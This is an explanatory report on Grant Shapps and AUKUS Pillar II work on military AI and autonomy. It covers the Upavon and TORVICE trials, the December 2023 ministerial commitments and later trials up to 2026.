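# Grant Shapps and AUKUS Pillar II cooperation on AI and autonomy

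## What is AUKUS Pillar II, and what had it done with AI before December 2023?

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, announced on 15 September 2021. Its best-known part, Pillar I, will give Australia nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines. Under Pillar II, the three countries develop other advanced military technology together, including artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous vehicles, which carry out some tasks without step-by-step human control. Documents about Pillar II also often use the word "uncrewed", which means only that nobody is aboard.

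The AUKUS leaders first named four areas for Pillar II and added another four in April 2022, according to Brooke-Holland's *AUKUS pillar 2* (2024), a briefing for members of the UK Parliament. The White House's *Implementation of the Australia – United Kingdom – United States Partnership* (2022) set out an aim for each of the eight. The Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)* (2024) classes six of them as technological and two, innovation and information sharing, as functional.

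| Area | Named in | Aim as of April 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undersea capabilities | September 2021 | Autonomous underwater vehicles, with first trials planned for 2023 |
| Quantum technologies | September 2021 | Positioning, navigation and timing, to begin with |
| AI and autonomy | September 2021 | Faster and more precise decisions; systems that keep working under enemy interference |
| Advanced cyber | September 2021 | Protection of critical communications and operations systems |
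| Hypersonic and counter-hypersonic capabilities | April 2022 | Quicker development of very fast weapons and of defences against them |
| Electronic warfare | April 2022 | Shared tools and techniques for operating where the radio spectrum is contested |
| Innovation | April 2022 | Quicker military use of commercial technology |
| Information sharing | April 2022 | More and faster exchange of sensitive information, first of all for the other areas |

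A working group drawn from all three countries leads each area. A joint steering group oversees the working groups, and a group of senior officials gives overall direction. Brooke-Holland points out that the governments keep many of the activities classified, so outsiders learn of progress mainly from joint statements and press releases. This limits what they can conclude about the AI work.

Grant Shapps, a Conservative politician, succeeded Ben Wallace as UK Defence Secretary on 31 August 2023 (BBC News, 2023). He had previously been energy secretary (Markson, 2023). He left the defence post in July 2024, after his party lost the general election. Within his ministry, a more junior minister, the Minister for Defence Procurement, was responsible for Pillar II.

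### The Upavon trial, April 2023

AUKUS held its first AI trial four months before Shapps took office, at Upavon Airfield in Wiltshire, south-west England. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the British defence ministry, organised it. More than 70 military and civilian defence staff and contractors took part. Most of the public detail comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's press release of 26 May, *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023), and a shorter announcement by the Australian Department of Defence (2023) on the same day. Press coverage such as Breaking Defense's *The AI side of AUKUS* (2023) followed the ministry's text closely and added no measurements.

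For the surveillance task, drones flew over a set of ground vehicles, and software had to pick out the military targets and track them in real time. Britain supplied the Ghost drone, made by Blue Bear, and Australia supplied the CT220, made by Boeing and Insitu. The drones flew as a swarm, sharing data and coordinating with one another. The ground vehicles included a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior armoured vehicle and a Viking uncrewed ground vehicle. The organisers had also hired two older vehicles, an Abbot self-propelled gun and an OT-90 infantry fighting vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc.

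The ministry said that these vehicles and drones were used to test target identification, but did not say which were the targets. The hired Abbot and OT-90 were almost certainly among them. The British Army retired its last Abbots in 1995, and the OT-90 is a Czechoslovak-built derivative of a Soviet design, according to The War Zone's *Drone Swarms Got Targeting System Updates In Flight In Recent AUKUS Demo*. The vehicles were most likely hired to show the software equipment that it had not seen before or that resembled an opponent's.

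The ministry's list includes no American drones or vehicles, though it may be incomplete. American participants included the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army's centre for ground vehicle systems and the Pentagon's research and engineering office, so the United States seems to have contributed mostly software and expertise.

Teams from the three countries jointly trained machine-learning models to recognise objects in images, then tested and evaluated them. They flew the models on each other's drones. While the drones were in the air, the teams updated the models to include new targets and shared the updated versions between the three countries. Senior officials from each government watched, and the Australian delegation visited on 28 April.

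No weapons were fired during the mission, which the Australian Department of Defence described as intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. A later AUKUS trial also included attacking targets, with drones that allowed a human operator to "locate, disable and destroy" them on the ground, according to the UK government.

### How a shared model is trained, updated and exchanged

None of the three governments published the technical design of the Upavon models, but recognition software of this kind generally works the same way. Engineers collect many images and label each vehicle's location and type by hand. A training program runs the model on these images, compares its output with the human labels, and adjusts the model's many internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the model can take a new image and return a location, a label such as "tank", and a score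 for how strongly the image matches that label.

A recognition model can identify only the types of vehicle it was trained to label. If it was trained on the Challenger 2 and the Warrior, it has no category for an OT-90, so it may miss the vehicle or, worse, report it as a Warrior. It can also fail to recognise a known vehicle if netting or bad light makes it look unlike the training images. The War Zone noted that such systems are only as good as their databases, which leaves them vulnerable when an unknown threat appears mid-mission.

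Operators can teach the model to recognise a new vehicle by retraining it. They collect and label images of the vehicle, then run the training program again from the existing weights so that the model does not have to start from scratch. They have to include some of the old images, because a model trained only on the new vehicle can get worse at recognising everything else. They then test the retrained model and load its weights onto the drone. According to Forces News' *Aukus looks to drive AI into military capabilities after 'world firsts'*, the retraining at Upavon was meant to improve performance on known targets and enable the model to recognise emerging ones.

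According to the Australian announcement, the retraining took place "at the edge", which in computing means on or near the device that uses the model rather than in a distant data centre. The training could have run on either the drone's own computer or a nearby ground station that sent the new weights up by radio. The difference matters in war because a drone that can retrain itself does not need a radio link to do so. It is unclear from the published accounts where the training ran, or how much of the labelling people did by hand.

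To exchange a model, one country sends another the file of weights, and the recipient can then recognise the new vehicle without having photographed it. The recipient's drone must have software that can run the file, a powerful enough processor and the same list of labels. Its camera must also produce images reasonably like those in the training set. A model that learned from one drone's camera at one height may do worse on a different aircraft flying higher. It therefore matters that the partners used exchanged models on two different types of drone rather than only sending each other the files. They did something comparable at sea in the same year. Dstl (2023) reported in December that British algorithms had processed data on US maritime patrol aircraft for the first time.

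The ministry gave three reasons for sharing AI and the data behind it: access to the best AI, less duplicated effort, and interoperability, which is the ability of different countries' forces and equipment to work together. In the Upavon scenario, if an Australian drone meets an unfamiliar vehicle in the morning, British and American drones could recognise the same vehicle by the afternoon. Without sharing, each country would have to meet the vehicle, photograph it and retrain its own model, and until then the three forces might report the same object under three names on one battlefield. But an error in a shared model, such as mistaking a civilian truck for a rocket launcher, reaches all three forces as quickly as an improvement does.

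### What the partners published about Upavon

Britain and Australia both described the in-flight retraining and the exchange of models as world firsts. The War Zone noted that the US Air Force had already updated target-recognition algorithms on a U-2 spy plane in flight. Loading a new algorithm is a smaller step than training one during the mission, so the retraining claim may well hold, but it is a narrower first than it sounds. The exchange of models between three countries looks like the more distinctive achievement, and it most needed a partnership.

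Public accounts describe how well the procedure worked only in general terms. Hugh Jeffrey, the senior Australian official present, said that he saw models "rapidly updated" and "immediately shared", but neither government said how many minutes this took. Nor did they publish the share of targets that the drones found, the number of false alarms, or the accuracy before and after retraining. They also gave no figure for how much accuracy a model lost when it moved from one country's drone to another's, which would be the most useful single number for judging whether sharing is worthwhile. The releases are good evidence that the three countries ran the procedure from end to end at least once, on a friendly airfield, but they provide no evidence about its reliability.

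### TORVICE, September and October 2023

The next AUKUS trial, Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment (TORVICE), dealt with interference by an opponent, a problem that the accounts of Upavon do not mention. It ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia. The dates come from a Dstl spokesperson quoted in the defence publication Janes (Savage, 2024). Shapps had been in his post for four days when the trial began, so its planning, like the whole of the Upavon trial, took place under Wallace.

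Britain brought two Vikings, six-wheeled vehicles that can carry up to 750 kilograms. The United States brought a Jeep and two Ford Raptors fitted with a self-driving system that the US Army had developed. Australia played the attacker. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024), the vehicles were unarmed stand-ins for uncrewed missile launchers and for the ground vehicles that would work alongside them on long-range strikes. They ran many missions. Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* gives the example of route reconnaissance, in which a vehicle drives ahead to check whether others can follow.

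During these missions Australian scientists subjected the vehicles to attacks of three types:

- **Electronic warfare**, which uses radio energy against an opponent's equipment. Jamming, the commonest form, can cut a vehicle off from its operators and from the other vehicles in its network.
- **Lasers** aimed at optical sensors. A dazzled camera may not see a ditch or a person in the road.
- **Attacks on positioning, navigation and timing**, which means above all satellite navigation such as GPS. An attacker can drown out the signal, in which case the vehicle at least has a chance to notice the loss, or can imitate it with a false one, in which case the vehicle may carry on confidently to the wrong place.

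The governments did not disclose which techniques the scientists used within each type, or at what strength. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2024), the trial measured whether vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected to the network. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official in charge of trusted AI and autonomy, spoke of "rigorous red teaming", in which an organisation's own specialists play the enemy to find weaknesses before a real enemy does.

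Upavon had tested whether software could recognise a vehicle and learn a new one quickly. TORVICE tested whether a machine could keep working while somebody tried to stop it. A drone that recognises tanks perfectly on a clear day may still be useless once it loses its link. The two trials are related because swapping models between countries in mid-mission depends on the radio links that an enemy would jam first. The public accounts describe no test of both together in 2023, with no mention of jamming in the Upavon releases or of exchanging models in the TORVICE releases.

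It is less clear how much of TORVICE was new to AUKUS. Breaking Defense's *AUKUS nations take aim at robotic ground vehicles* reports that the US Army and Australian defence officials had cooperated on related work before, and that this round took place under AUKUS. The partnership's main addition may have been British participation, but too little has been published to be sure.

Even less is publicly known about the results. Dstl predicted that the outcomes "will improve" the resilience of AUKUS systems, but nobody published the share of missions that the vehicles completed under attack, or the share they completed when left alone, which is the baseline needed for comparison. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since an adversary could use a list of what stops an allied robot, but it also means that readers cannot tell whether the vehicles withstood the jamming. The quotations are also of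 limited use as testimony, because the Australian Department of Defence attributed a remark about how robotic vehicles react in contested environments to its scientist Shane Canney, while U.S. Indo-Pacific Command attributed the same sentence, word for word, to Peter Shoubridge.

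## What did the three ministers agree in California, and what did Shapps say about AI?

Eight weeks after TORVICE ended, Shapps travelled to California to meet Lloyd Austin, the US Secretary of Defense, and Richard Marles, Australia's Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Defence. They met on 1 December 2023, which was 2 December in Australia, so official accounts give both dates. Austin hosted the meeting at the headquarters of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. A Defense Daily photo caption places the ministers' briefing in Mountain View. It was the AUKUS defence ministers' second meeting. Wallace had attended the first, at the Pentagon a year earlier, according to the UK Government's *AUKUS Defence Ministerial Joint Statement* (2022).

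The ministers listed 12 items under Pillar II in their joint statement, four of which involve AI or autonomy (Australian Department of Defence, *AUKUS Defense Ministers Meeting Joint Statement*, 2023).

| Commitment | What the ministers promised | Stage of the work, in their words | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maritime autonomy series | Joint experiments and exercises with uncrewed maritime systems | "will undertake" | None in the statement |
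| Anti-submarine warfare | Common AI algorithms to process data from all three countries' sonobuoys | "have demonstrated and will deploy" | None |
| RAAIT | AI for protecting forces, precision targeting and surveillance | "are delivering" | Entry into national programmes in 2024 |
| Undersea vehicles | Launch and recovery through the torpedo tubes of existing submarines | "are integrating" | None |

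### The four commitments on AI and autonomy

In the maritime series, the three forces would operate uncrewed systems together and share and process one another's data to give commanders a live picture of what is happening at sea. The ministers also wanted the series to increase the "sophistication and scale" of autonomous systems, and invited defence companies to take part. They did not specify the vessels, locations or number of exercises. Austin told reporters that the series would begin in 2024.

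The anti-submarine commitment concerned sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines, and the P-8A, a maritime patrol aircraft that all three countries fly. The crew usually drops a pattern of sonobuoys, and each lowers a microphone into the water and transmits what it picks up. Operators on the aircraft look for signs of a submarine, such as the steady tones of its machinery, among the noise of merchant ships, animals and weather. A few people can examine only so many signals at once, but an algorithm can screen them all and point the operators to the most suspicious. The ministers promised "timely high-volume data analysis", which suggests this kind of use, although they published no technical details.

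The commitment to "common" algorithms is important because, if the three countries run the same algorithms and can read each other's sonobuoy data, a British crew could use a field of buoys laid by an Australian aircraft. The ministers said the algorithms would run on "multiple systems" but named only the P-8A.

Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT) was the main AUKUS project on AI for uncrewed vehicles, and the ministers traced it to the Upavon and TORVICE trials. It was the only one of the four commitments for which the statement gave a date. The three countries said only that they "aim to integrate" the technology into national programmes in 2024, for use on land and at sea. The ministers did not define integration, so a country could claim to have met the target by fitting the software to vehicles in service, or merely by adding it to an existing research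 programme. The maritime part was ambitious, because both trials had taken place on or over land.

The undersea commitment is about autonomy, although the ministers didn't use that word or "uncrewed" to describe it. Radio waves travel very poorly through seawater, so a vehicle that leaves a submarine has to do much of its navigation and sensing without an operator. Launching and recovering it through the torpedo tubes avoids adding a hatch to the hull, but the vehicle can be no wider than a torpedo. Recovery is harder than launch because the vehicle must find the submerged submarine and line up with a narrow opening. The ministers wanted such vehicles for surveillance and to attack targets.

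The other eight items were quantum navigation, a network of three deep-space radars, cyber security for naval suppliers, a forum for agreeing common military requirements, prize competitions for companies, easier defence trade, a standing industry forum and a network of defence investors.

The ministers set no budget or measure of success, such as a number of aircraft to equip, for any of the four AI and autonomy commitments. They affirmed that all AUKUS work would comply with international law, but added no specific rule for AI, such as how much control a person must keep over the precision targeting that RAAIT was meant to improve. Given the secrecy around Pillar II, such budgets and rules may exist but not be public.

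### New promises and work already under way

The ministers "endorsed" these initiatives, according to the joint statement. The word is accurate because officials and scientists had already started work on at least three of the four. The partners had demonstrated the sonobuoy algorithms before the meeting, and the first RAAIT demonstration had taken place under Wallace. Undersea vehicles had been on the Pillar II agenda since 2021. Shapps told Parliament that the anti-submarine and undersea work followed successful trials in November, in which the Royal Navy patrol ship HMS Tamar took part off eastern Australia.

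Of the four undertakings, only the maritime series was new. The ministers did not say which government had proposed it, so nothing in their statement supports crediting the idea to Shapps. In California, he publicly committed Britain to all four as defence secretary.

The House of Commons Library's *AUKUS Pillar 2 Advanced Capabilities Programmes* (2023) had noted three weeks earlier that James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, was in charge of Pillar II. Cartlidge also answered parliamentary questions about it. When an MP asked the Defence Secretary in January 2024 what progress he had made on AI in AUKUS, Cartlidge replied on his behalf and described RAAIT (*AUKUS*, 2024). In March, Cartlidge gave evidence alongside a senior civil servant and a general to the inquiry into military AI recorded in the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK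 defence* (2024).

### What the ministers told reporters

After the meeting, each minister made a short speech and took questions. The transcript in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, San Francisco* (2023) is garbled in places, especially in Shapps's remarks, so it is more reliable for the subjects the ministers chose than for their exact words.

Austin highlighted two Pillar II initiatives, the maritime autonomy series and the prize competitions, and named AI, electronic warfare and quantum technology as areas in which the partners were innovating. Marles called the meeting a watershed for Pillar II and listed quantum technology, the space radars and "resilient artificial intelligence". He was the only one of the three who told reporters what the AI was meant to do in a weapon system, saying it would lead to "resilient precision targeting".

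Shapps began with a story from the Second World War. Eighty years earlier, a US Navy ship off Guadalcanal had shot down a dive bomber using a shell with a proximity fuse. The fuse, a small radio device, sensed the aircraft and set off the explosive as the shell passed close by without hitting it. Shapps credited the fuse to William Butement, whom he called a brilliant Australian scientist working in London, and said the research then went to the United States. He used the story to show what the three countries could achieve by pooling their scientists.

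The fuse is a good example of allied research, but sharing AI is a different kind of task. Britain handed over its early research on the fuse, and American engineers and factories turned it into a product they could mass-produce. Recognition models need regular retraining, so the partners have to keep exchanging data for as long as they use the models.

In the rest of his speech, Shapps discussed the torpedo-tube vehicles, quantum navigation, data sharing with the P-8A and, at greatest length, the space radars. According to the transcript, he did not mention AI in connection with the P-8A or anything else.

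Shapps mentioned AI only when Lolita Baldor of the Associated Press asked him and Marles which technologies mattered most to their countries. Marles chose long-range strike, including resilient precision targeting, along with maritime autonomy and "decision advantage", meaning quicker decisions based on better information. He said he chose these because Australia is an island nation far from most other countries. Shapps said Pillar II was the part that excited him, because Britain had already operated nuclear submarines for nearly six decades. He listed AI and autonomy, cyber, electronic warfare, hypersonic weapons, quantum technology and undersea warfare, but declined to choose between them, saying nobody can see the future.

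He also said that there were "11 in total", which matches neither the eight official areas of Pillar II nor the 12 items in the joint statement. Shapps may have miscounted, or the transcriber may have misheard him. The six he named are the six technological areas of Pillar II, which suggests he was reciting the official list and put AI first because he thought of it first or because it was first on the page.

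Shapps's refusal to choose is reasonable as a forecast, since few people in 1940 would have picked the proximity fuse as a decisive weapon. It is less helpful as an account of policy, because a defence secretary has to divide a limited budget between technologies even if he can't predict which will matter. His answer didn't indicate what priority AI had in that budget.

### How Shapps presented the agreement in Britain

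Shapps's ministry issued a press release about the meeting, which the trade publication ADS Advance reposted as *UK advances partnership with US and Australia to strengthen security* (2023). In it Shapps said that AUKUS was entering "a new phase", a phrase Daly (2023) repeated in the Independent in *Defence Secretary hails 'new phase' of Aukus partnership*. He named three kinds of joint programme: threat detection, quantum technology and autonomous systems. Artificial intelligence does not appear in the release. The ministry described the anti-submarine project as joint processing of sonobuoy data, without mentioning that AI would do the processing, and left out RAAIT.

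In a written statement to Parliament on 4 December, Shapps (2023) also did not mention AI or RAAIT, though he gave the range of the space radars and the preferred site for the British one, a barracks in south-west Wales. He called the maritime series a "landmark" and said it would test how well the three countries' forces worked together and increase the use of autonomous systems. He covered the anti-submarine work and the undersea vehicles in a single sentence.

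Shapps most likely left AI out of his statement because he and his officials chose the items with the clearest appeal to British industry and voters. Secrecy does not explain the omission, since the joint statement was already public, Shapps gave MPs a link to it, and the ministry had publicised the Upavon trial of AI under AUKUS in May. An MP who read only his statement would have learned that Britain was going to test autonomous vessels, but not that it aimed to bring AI for precision targeting into its military programmes the following year. Cartlidge supplied at least the part about targeting in his answer six weeks later.

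### Shapps's later remarks on AI

On 15 January 2024 Shapps gave his best-known speech as Defence Secretary, *Defending Britain from a more dangerous world*, in which he argued that the world was moving from a post-war to a pre-war era. He did not mention AI, but he said Britain was "rapidly building" AUKUS. He presented both AUKUS and the Global Combat Air Programme, a project with Japan and Italy to build a fighter jet, as partnerships that would keep Britain ahead of its adversaries.

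Shapps made his fullest public remarks on AI and AUKUS in an interview with Fox News in February. He said that success in war had always depended on developing the best weapons or defences first, and that "it's no different with AI". He considered stronger alliances the most important response and gave AUKUS as his example. He explained that the partners were working on AI under Pillar II and predicted that this would strengthen their collective security.

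Shapps in effect argued that military advantage goes to whoever develops a technology first, that AI is such a technology, and that allies should therefore develop it together. The weak point is the assumption that allies develop technology faster together. Three countries can pool data and talent, but they also have to agree on requirements and security rules, which takes time. Shapps offered no example of AUKUS having produced a military AI system sooner than one country could have done alone. In the remarks that Fox News published, he also said nothing about whether such systems would be reliable or who would control them. The article discusses TORVICE and the need to keep humans involved, but those passages come from the reporter and Shoubridge, the Australian scientist.

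Shapps spoke about AI and about AUKUS several times during the spring, but usually separately. In April the government promised to raise defence spending to 2.5% of national income by 2030. In his introduction to the plan, *Defending Britain* (UK Government, 2024), Shapps listed AI, robotics and autonomous drones among the technologies Britain would invest in, but mentioned AUKUS only as the source of a new submarine. The plan reserved at least 5% of the defence budget for research and development from 2025–26 and made AI and autonomous systems priorities. These were national commitments, and the government earmarked none of the money for Pillar II.

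His speeches to MPs, collected in Parallel Parliament's *34 Grant Shapps debates involving the Ministry of Defence* (2024), follow much the same pattern. On 24 April he told the Commons that AUKUS would deliver "a range of cutting-edge kit" besides submarines, but did not say what kit. On 7 May he said that AI and other advances were transforming warfare, while discussing lessons from Ukraine and faster procurement. He had mentioned the partnership with Australia and the United States a little earlier, but only in connection with submarines. A week later, at a naval conference, he again spoke of AUKUS only as a submarine programme, according to the Council on Geostrategy's *First Sea Lord's Sea Power Conference 2024 Conference Proceedings* (2024).

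Shapps clearly regarded AI as important to British defence and AUKUS as important to Britain's alliances, but he seldom connected the two unless asked about one of them. A naval audience would expect to hear about submarines, though, and no minister can cover every programme in every speech.

### Consulting Japan and other countries

The most consequential Pillar II announcement of Shapps's remaining months came on 8 April 2024, when Marles, Shapps and Austin said in the *AUKUS Defense Ministers' Joint Statement* that they would consult other countries that year about joining individual Pillar II projects. They were "considering cooperation" with Japan, the only country they named. Shapps confirmed to Parliament that Pillar I would stay closed to new members.

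This was less than some observers had expected. InnovationAus reported that Rahm Emanuel, the US ambassador in Tokyo, had written in the Wall Street Journal that Japan was "about to become the first additional Pillar II partner". The ministers instead offered talks, with any cooperation to be agreed project by project.

In their announcement, the ministers wrote of improving awareness at sea through "networked autonomy", meaning autonomous systems that exchange data, but did not mention AI. The UK Government's *AUKUS partnership to consult with other nations including Japan on military capability* does list AI, along with autonomy, among the possible areas of cooperation. A week later, in a written statement to Parliament, Shapps (2024) included both in his list of Pillar II technologies, directly after saying that the partners were considering a role for Japan.

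Shapps told MPs that the three governments would weigh five things in choosing partners:

- technological innovation
- financing
- industrial strengths
- the ability to protect sensitive data and information
- the effect on peace and stability in the Indo-Pacific

Data protection is probably the hardest of these for AI projects to satisfy. A country that joins a shared recognition project may receive trained models and the images or sonar recordings behind them, and a leak would show an adversary what the allies can and cannot detect. Experiments in which each country brings its own uncrewed vessels can begin with much less data sharing, because the vessels only need to exchange positions and other basic data.

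The ministers recalled that they had intended to bring in other countries since AUKUS began, before Shapps took office, and they had already worked out principles for doing so. There is some evidence that Shapps was involved before the announcement. He and the Foreign Secretary, David Cameron, discussed AUKUS during a joint visit to Australia in March, according to a government answer reproduced in Alton's *Expansion of AUKUS* (2024). The three governments decided together to open consultations, and Shapps was one of the ministers who settled and announced the decision.

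In his *London Defence Conference 2024 Defence Secretary keynote* on 22 May, Shapps (2024) listed among the government's achievements an agreement with the United States and Australia to open up cooperation on advanced military capabilities to other nations. That description was rather generous, since in April the partners had agreed only to hold consultations.

Those talks turned towards autonomy only after Shapps had left office. In a later communiqué, which the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *AUKUS Defense Minister's Communique* reproduced, the AUKUS defence ministers welcomed progress with Japan on "an initial area of cooperation", making its maritime autonomous systems work with theirs. They were still consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea about which projects those countries might join.

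## What became of the AI and autonomy projects announced in California?

Between the California meeting and December 2026, the three countries' forces ran trials relevant to all four commitments on AI and autonomy. Australia also ordered more of two vehicles that the partners had tested together. But none of the governments reported that jointly developed AI had entered routine military service. The partners also missed the 2024 deadline for RAAIT under any strict interpretation of it.

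### RAAIT and the 2024 deadline

The next RAAIT trial took place in early 2024 at Project Convergence, an American-led exercise for testing new military technology with allies. Several drones from each country worked towards a common goal in the same airspace, while a joint team retrained the recognition models and loaded the new versions onto the drones. These details come from the UK government's August 2024 press release, *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*.

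The release describes drones that help a human operator destroy targets on the ground. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) referred to "simulated strike", so the drones most likely did not destroy real targets. The trial still went further than Upavon, where the software only had to find and follow vehicles. Kimberly Sablon of the Pentagon thought the training data had improved, because the coalition was no longer training its systems "solely on US operational data". The partners have not published a comparison showing how much the British and Australian data helped.

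The ministers had aimed to integrate RAAIT into national programmes in 2024. In its August release, the UK government wrote that the technology would join national platforms "once proven", so British officials did not yet regard it as proven with less than five months of the year left. The three countries signed a RAAIT Project Arrangement that year. Such an agreement normally settles who does what in a joint project, who pays and who may use the results. Signing it met the target on a loose reading, but no public account reports RAAIT technology on vehicles in service by the end of 2024 or in the two years after.

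The trials became more demanding. At Exercise Talisman Sabre in Australia in 2025, the partners put RAAIT technology on aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels and used it to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing, according to the Australian Department of Defence. A military headquarters directed the missions, which again included simulated strikes. In March 2026, at the British Army Warfighting Experiment on Salisbury Plain, the partners flew uncrewed aircraft and exchanged mission and sensor data through a shared command hub in near real time.

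The UK Ministry of Defence gave Parliament its most recent summary on 2 June 2026, in a written answer to an MP who had asked about progress on the AI stream of Pillar II. The ministry said that the partners had developed early versions of an "AUKUS AI Toolbox" and tested them at the Army Warfighting Experiment. The toolbox is meant to let the three countries train, retrain and share models quickly. Specialist teams had already done all of that by hand at Upavon, but a tool is probably more useful than a first demonstration because a force at war can't wait for a team of scientists to assemble. Even so, the partners were still testing early versions almost three years after Upavon, and the ministry did not describe anything in the AI stream as being in service.

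The ministry also told Parliament that the 2025 exercise included the "first-ever integration of AI-enabled autonomous systems". In August 2024 the UK government had already claimed a first for integrating autonomy and AI at Project Convergence. Officials may have meant different things, perhaps drones alone in one case and a mix of aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels in the other, but the number of announced firsts is still a poor measure of progress.

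In September 2026 Britain and the United States were also starting a separate partnership on AI and autonomy, according to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026). The partnership links a British taskforce for rapid AI delivery with the Pentagon's chief AI office to speed up AI-enabled equipment that works across both forces. RAAIT has a similar purpose but includes Australia. The partnership could contribute to the AUKUS work or compete with it for the same few specialists.

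### AI for submarine hunting on the P-8A

The sonobuoy project has come closer to routine military use. In July 2025, again at Talisman Sabre, the partners ran their jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A for the first time. The software collects and analyses signals from all three countries' sonobuoys, estimates whether a sound comes from a submarine or something else, and shows the crew the results. Wing Commander Kate Conroy, who led on responsible AI for the Australian project, said "AI is a helper, not a decider" in the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025).

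Before the flight, the project team tested new versions of the algorithms against each other in March 2025 at Black Widow, a US Navy exercise, presumably by running them on the same sonobuoy data. According to Captain Adam Allica, an Australian project leader, the models help crews find submarines faster than human operators could alone.

The software must be accurate as well as fast, because submarines are rare and other sources of sound are common. Suppose it examines 1,000 sounds, one of which comes from a submarine. If it detects 90% of submarines and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, the crew will probably be alerted to the submarine, along with about 20 false alarms. Engineers can make the software stricter to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more of the quietest submarines. These numbers are invented for illustration, and the governments have published no real ones.

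The Australian flight partly fulfils the promise to deploy the algorithms, because the software worked live on a front-line aircraft flown by a regular squadron. But the flight was part of an exercise, and in its answer of June 2026 the ministry said only that the partners had developed algorithms "for use on" the three countries' aircraft. Neither account includes a flight on a British P-8A.

### Maritime Big Play

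The partners started the maritime autonomy series in 2024, as Austin had said they would, and called it Maritime Big Play. The main event that year was Exercise Autonomous Warrior in October at Jervis Bay, New South Wales. Hundreds of military and company staff operated 30 systems from the three countries while Japan observed, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II in action at Exercise Autonomous Warrior 2024* (2024). The Australian systems included Ghost Shark, an extra-large autonomous underwater vehicle, and Bluebottle, an uncrewed surface vessel.

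Operators in the United States controlled vehicles near Jervis Bay, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled vehicles off the American coast. This is hard with equipment from many manufacturers, because each tends to use its own control software. Linking three national control systems to ten types of vehicle would take 30 separate connections, but with a shared standard it would take only 13, one for each control system and each type of vehicle. The partners tested an American product of this kind, the Common Control System, and planned to combine the best parts of all three countries' systems into an AUKUS version, according to US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Partners Complete Successful Tests of Autonomous and Networked Systems* (2024). Heidi Shyu, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, argued that working together would also cut the cost of buying and maintaining equipment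 and training people to use it.

In July 2025 operators in Australia controlled Excalibur, a 12-metre British uncrewed submarine, while it was under water near Britain. They were more than 10,000 miles from its home port of Plymouth. The Royal Navy (2025) called this the first time that Britain and Australia had shown they could operate such a vessel interchangeably. The trial is better evidence about communications and shared procedures than about AI. The Royal Navy did not explain how the commands reached the submerged vessel, or how much Excalibur did by itself between commands. According to Barton, in *UK's Submarine Delivery Agency hands Excalibur XLUUV over to Royal Navy*, Excalibur was still a trials vessel, and the defence ministry's submarine agency handed it over to the navy only in December 2025.

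A further exercise on Australia's east coast in late 2025 involved over 200 people and about 30 systems, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026). The ministers had wanted the series to increase the scale of autonomous systems, but the number of systems was about the same as at Jervis Bay a year earlier. That number is a crude measure, because well-connected systems can achieve more than the same number operating separately.

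For 2026 the partners planned a shared approach to command-and-control software, a common baseline for autonomy and a simulated test environment, according to the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (2026). They had been discussing common control software since at least 2024, so this part of the work has been slow. In October 2026 they met again off Southern California, Singsit reported. They spent a week in San Diego practising hunting submarines, attacking targets, delivering supplies under threat and operating on the seabed. Britain led the anti-submarine part and contributed 13 uncrewed surface vehicles, four underwater gliders and two practice targets from six companies, according to Naval Today's *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026).

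### Undersea vehicles and the first signature project

The British submarine HMS Astute has launched and recovered an undersea vehicle through a torpedo tube, as the ministers promised in California. It used an IVER4, made by the American company L3Harris (Di Felice, 2025, *British submarine fires underwater drone from torpedo tube*). The American submarine USS Delaware did the same with a REMUS 600 while deployed away from its home waters, according to Seapower's *REMUS 620 Validated for Torpedo Tube Deployment*.

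The US Navy has also tested a newer vehicle, the REMUS 620, with a full-size copy of a submarine's torpedo tube in a lake in New York State. The vehicle navigated to the submerged tube on its own and docked with a capsule inside it, according to WorkBoat's *Navy, Huntington Ingalls, Woods Hole achieve successful UUV retrieval test*. These are technical advances, but it is unclear how much AUKUS contributed, since the British and American navies used different vehicles and each worked with their own industrial partners.

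The partners took a different direction on 30 May 2026, when Marles, the US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and the UK Defence Secretary John Healey announced the first "signature project" of Pillar II at a meeting in Singapore. According to the UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026), the three countries will develop payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles and the systems needed to use them, with deliveries starting in 2027. A payload is whatever a vehicle carries to do its job, such as a sensor or a weapon, so each country can keep its own vehicles and share the payloads.

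Five months later Britain took the lead on three payloads:

- **A synthetic aperture sonar.** The sonar sends out pulses as the vehicle moves and combines the echoes, which gives a picture as sharp as one from a much longer instrument.
- **A deployable anti-submarine sensor.**
- **A "non-kinetic effector".** The term covers devices that act on a target without physically striking it, for example by jamming or deceiving it. The government did not say which kind it had in mind.

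The government expects the payloads to detect and classify threats, which is similar to what the sonobuoy algorithms do. It has not said whether the payloads will use AI developed under AUKUS.

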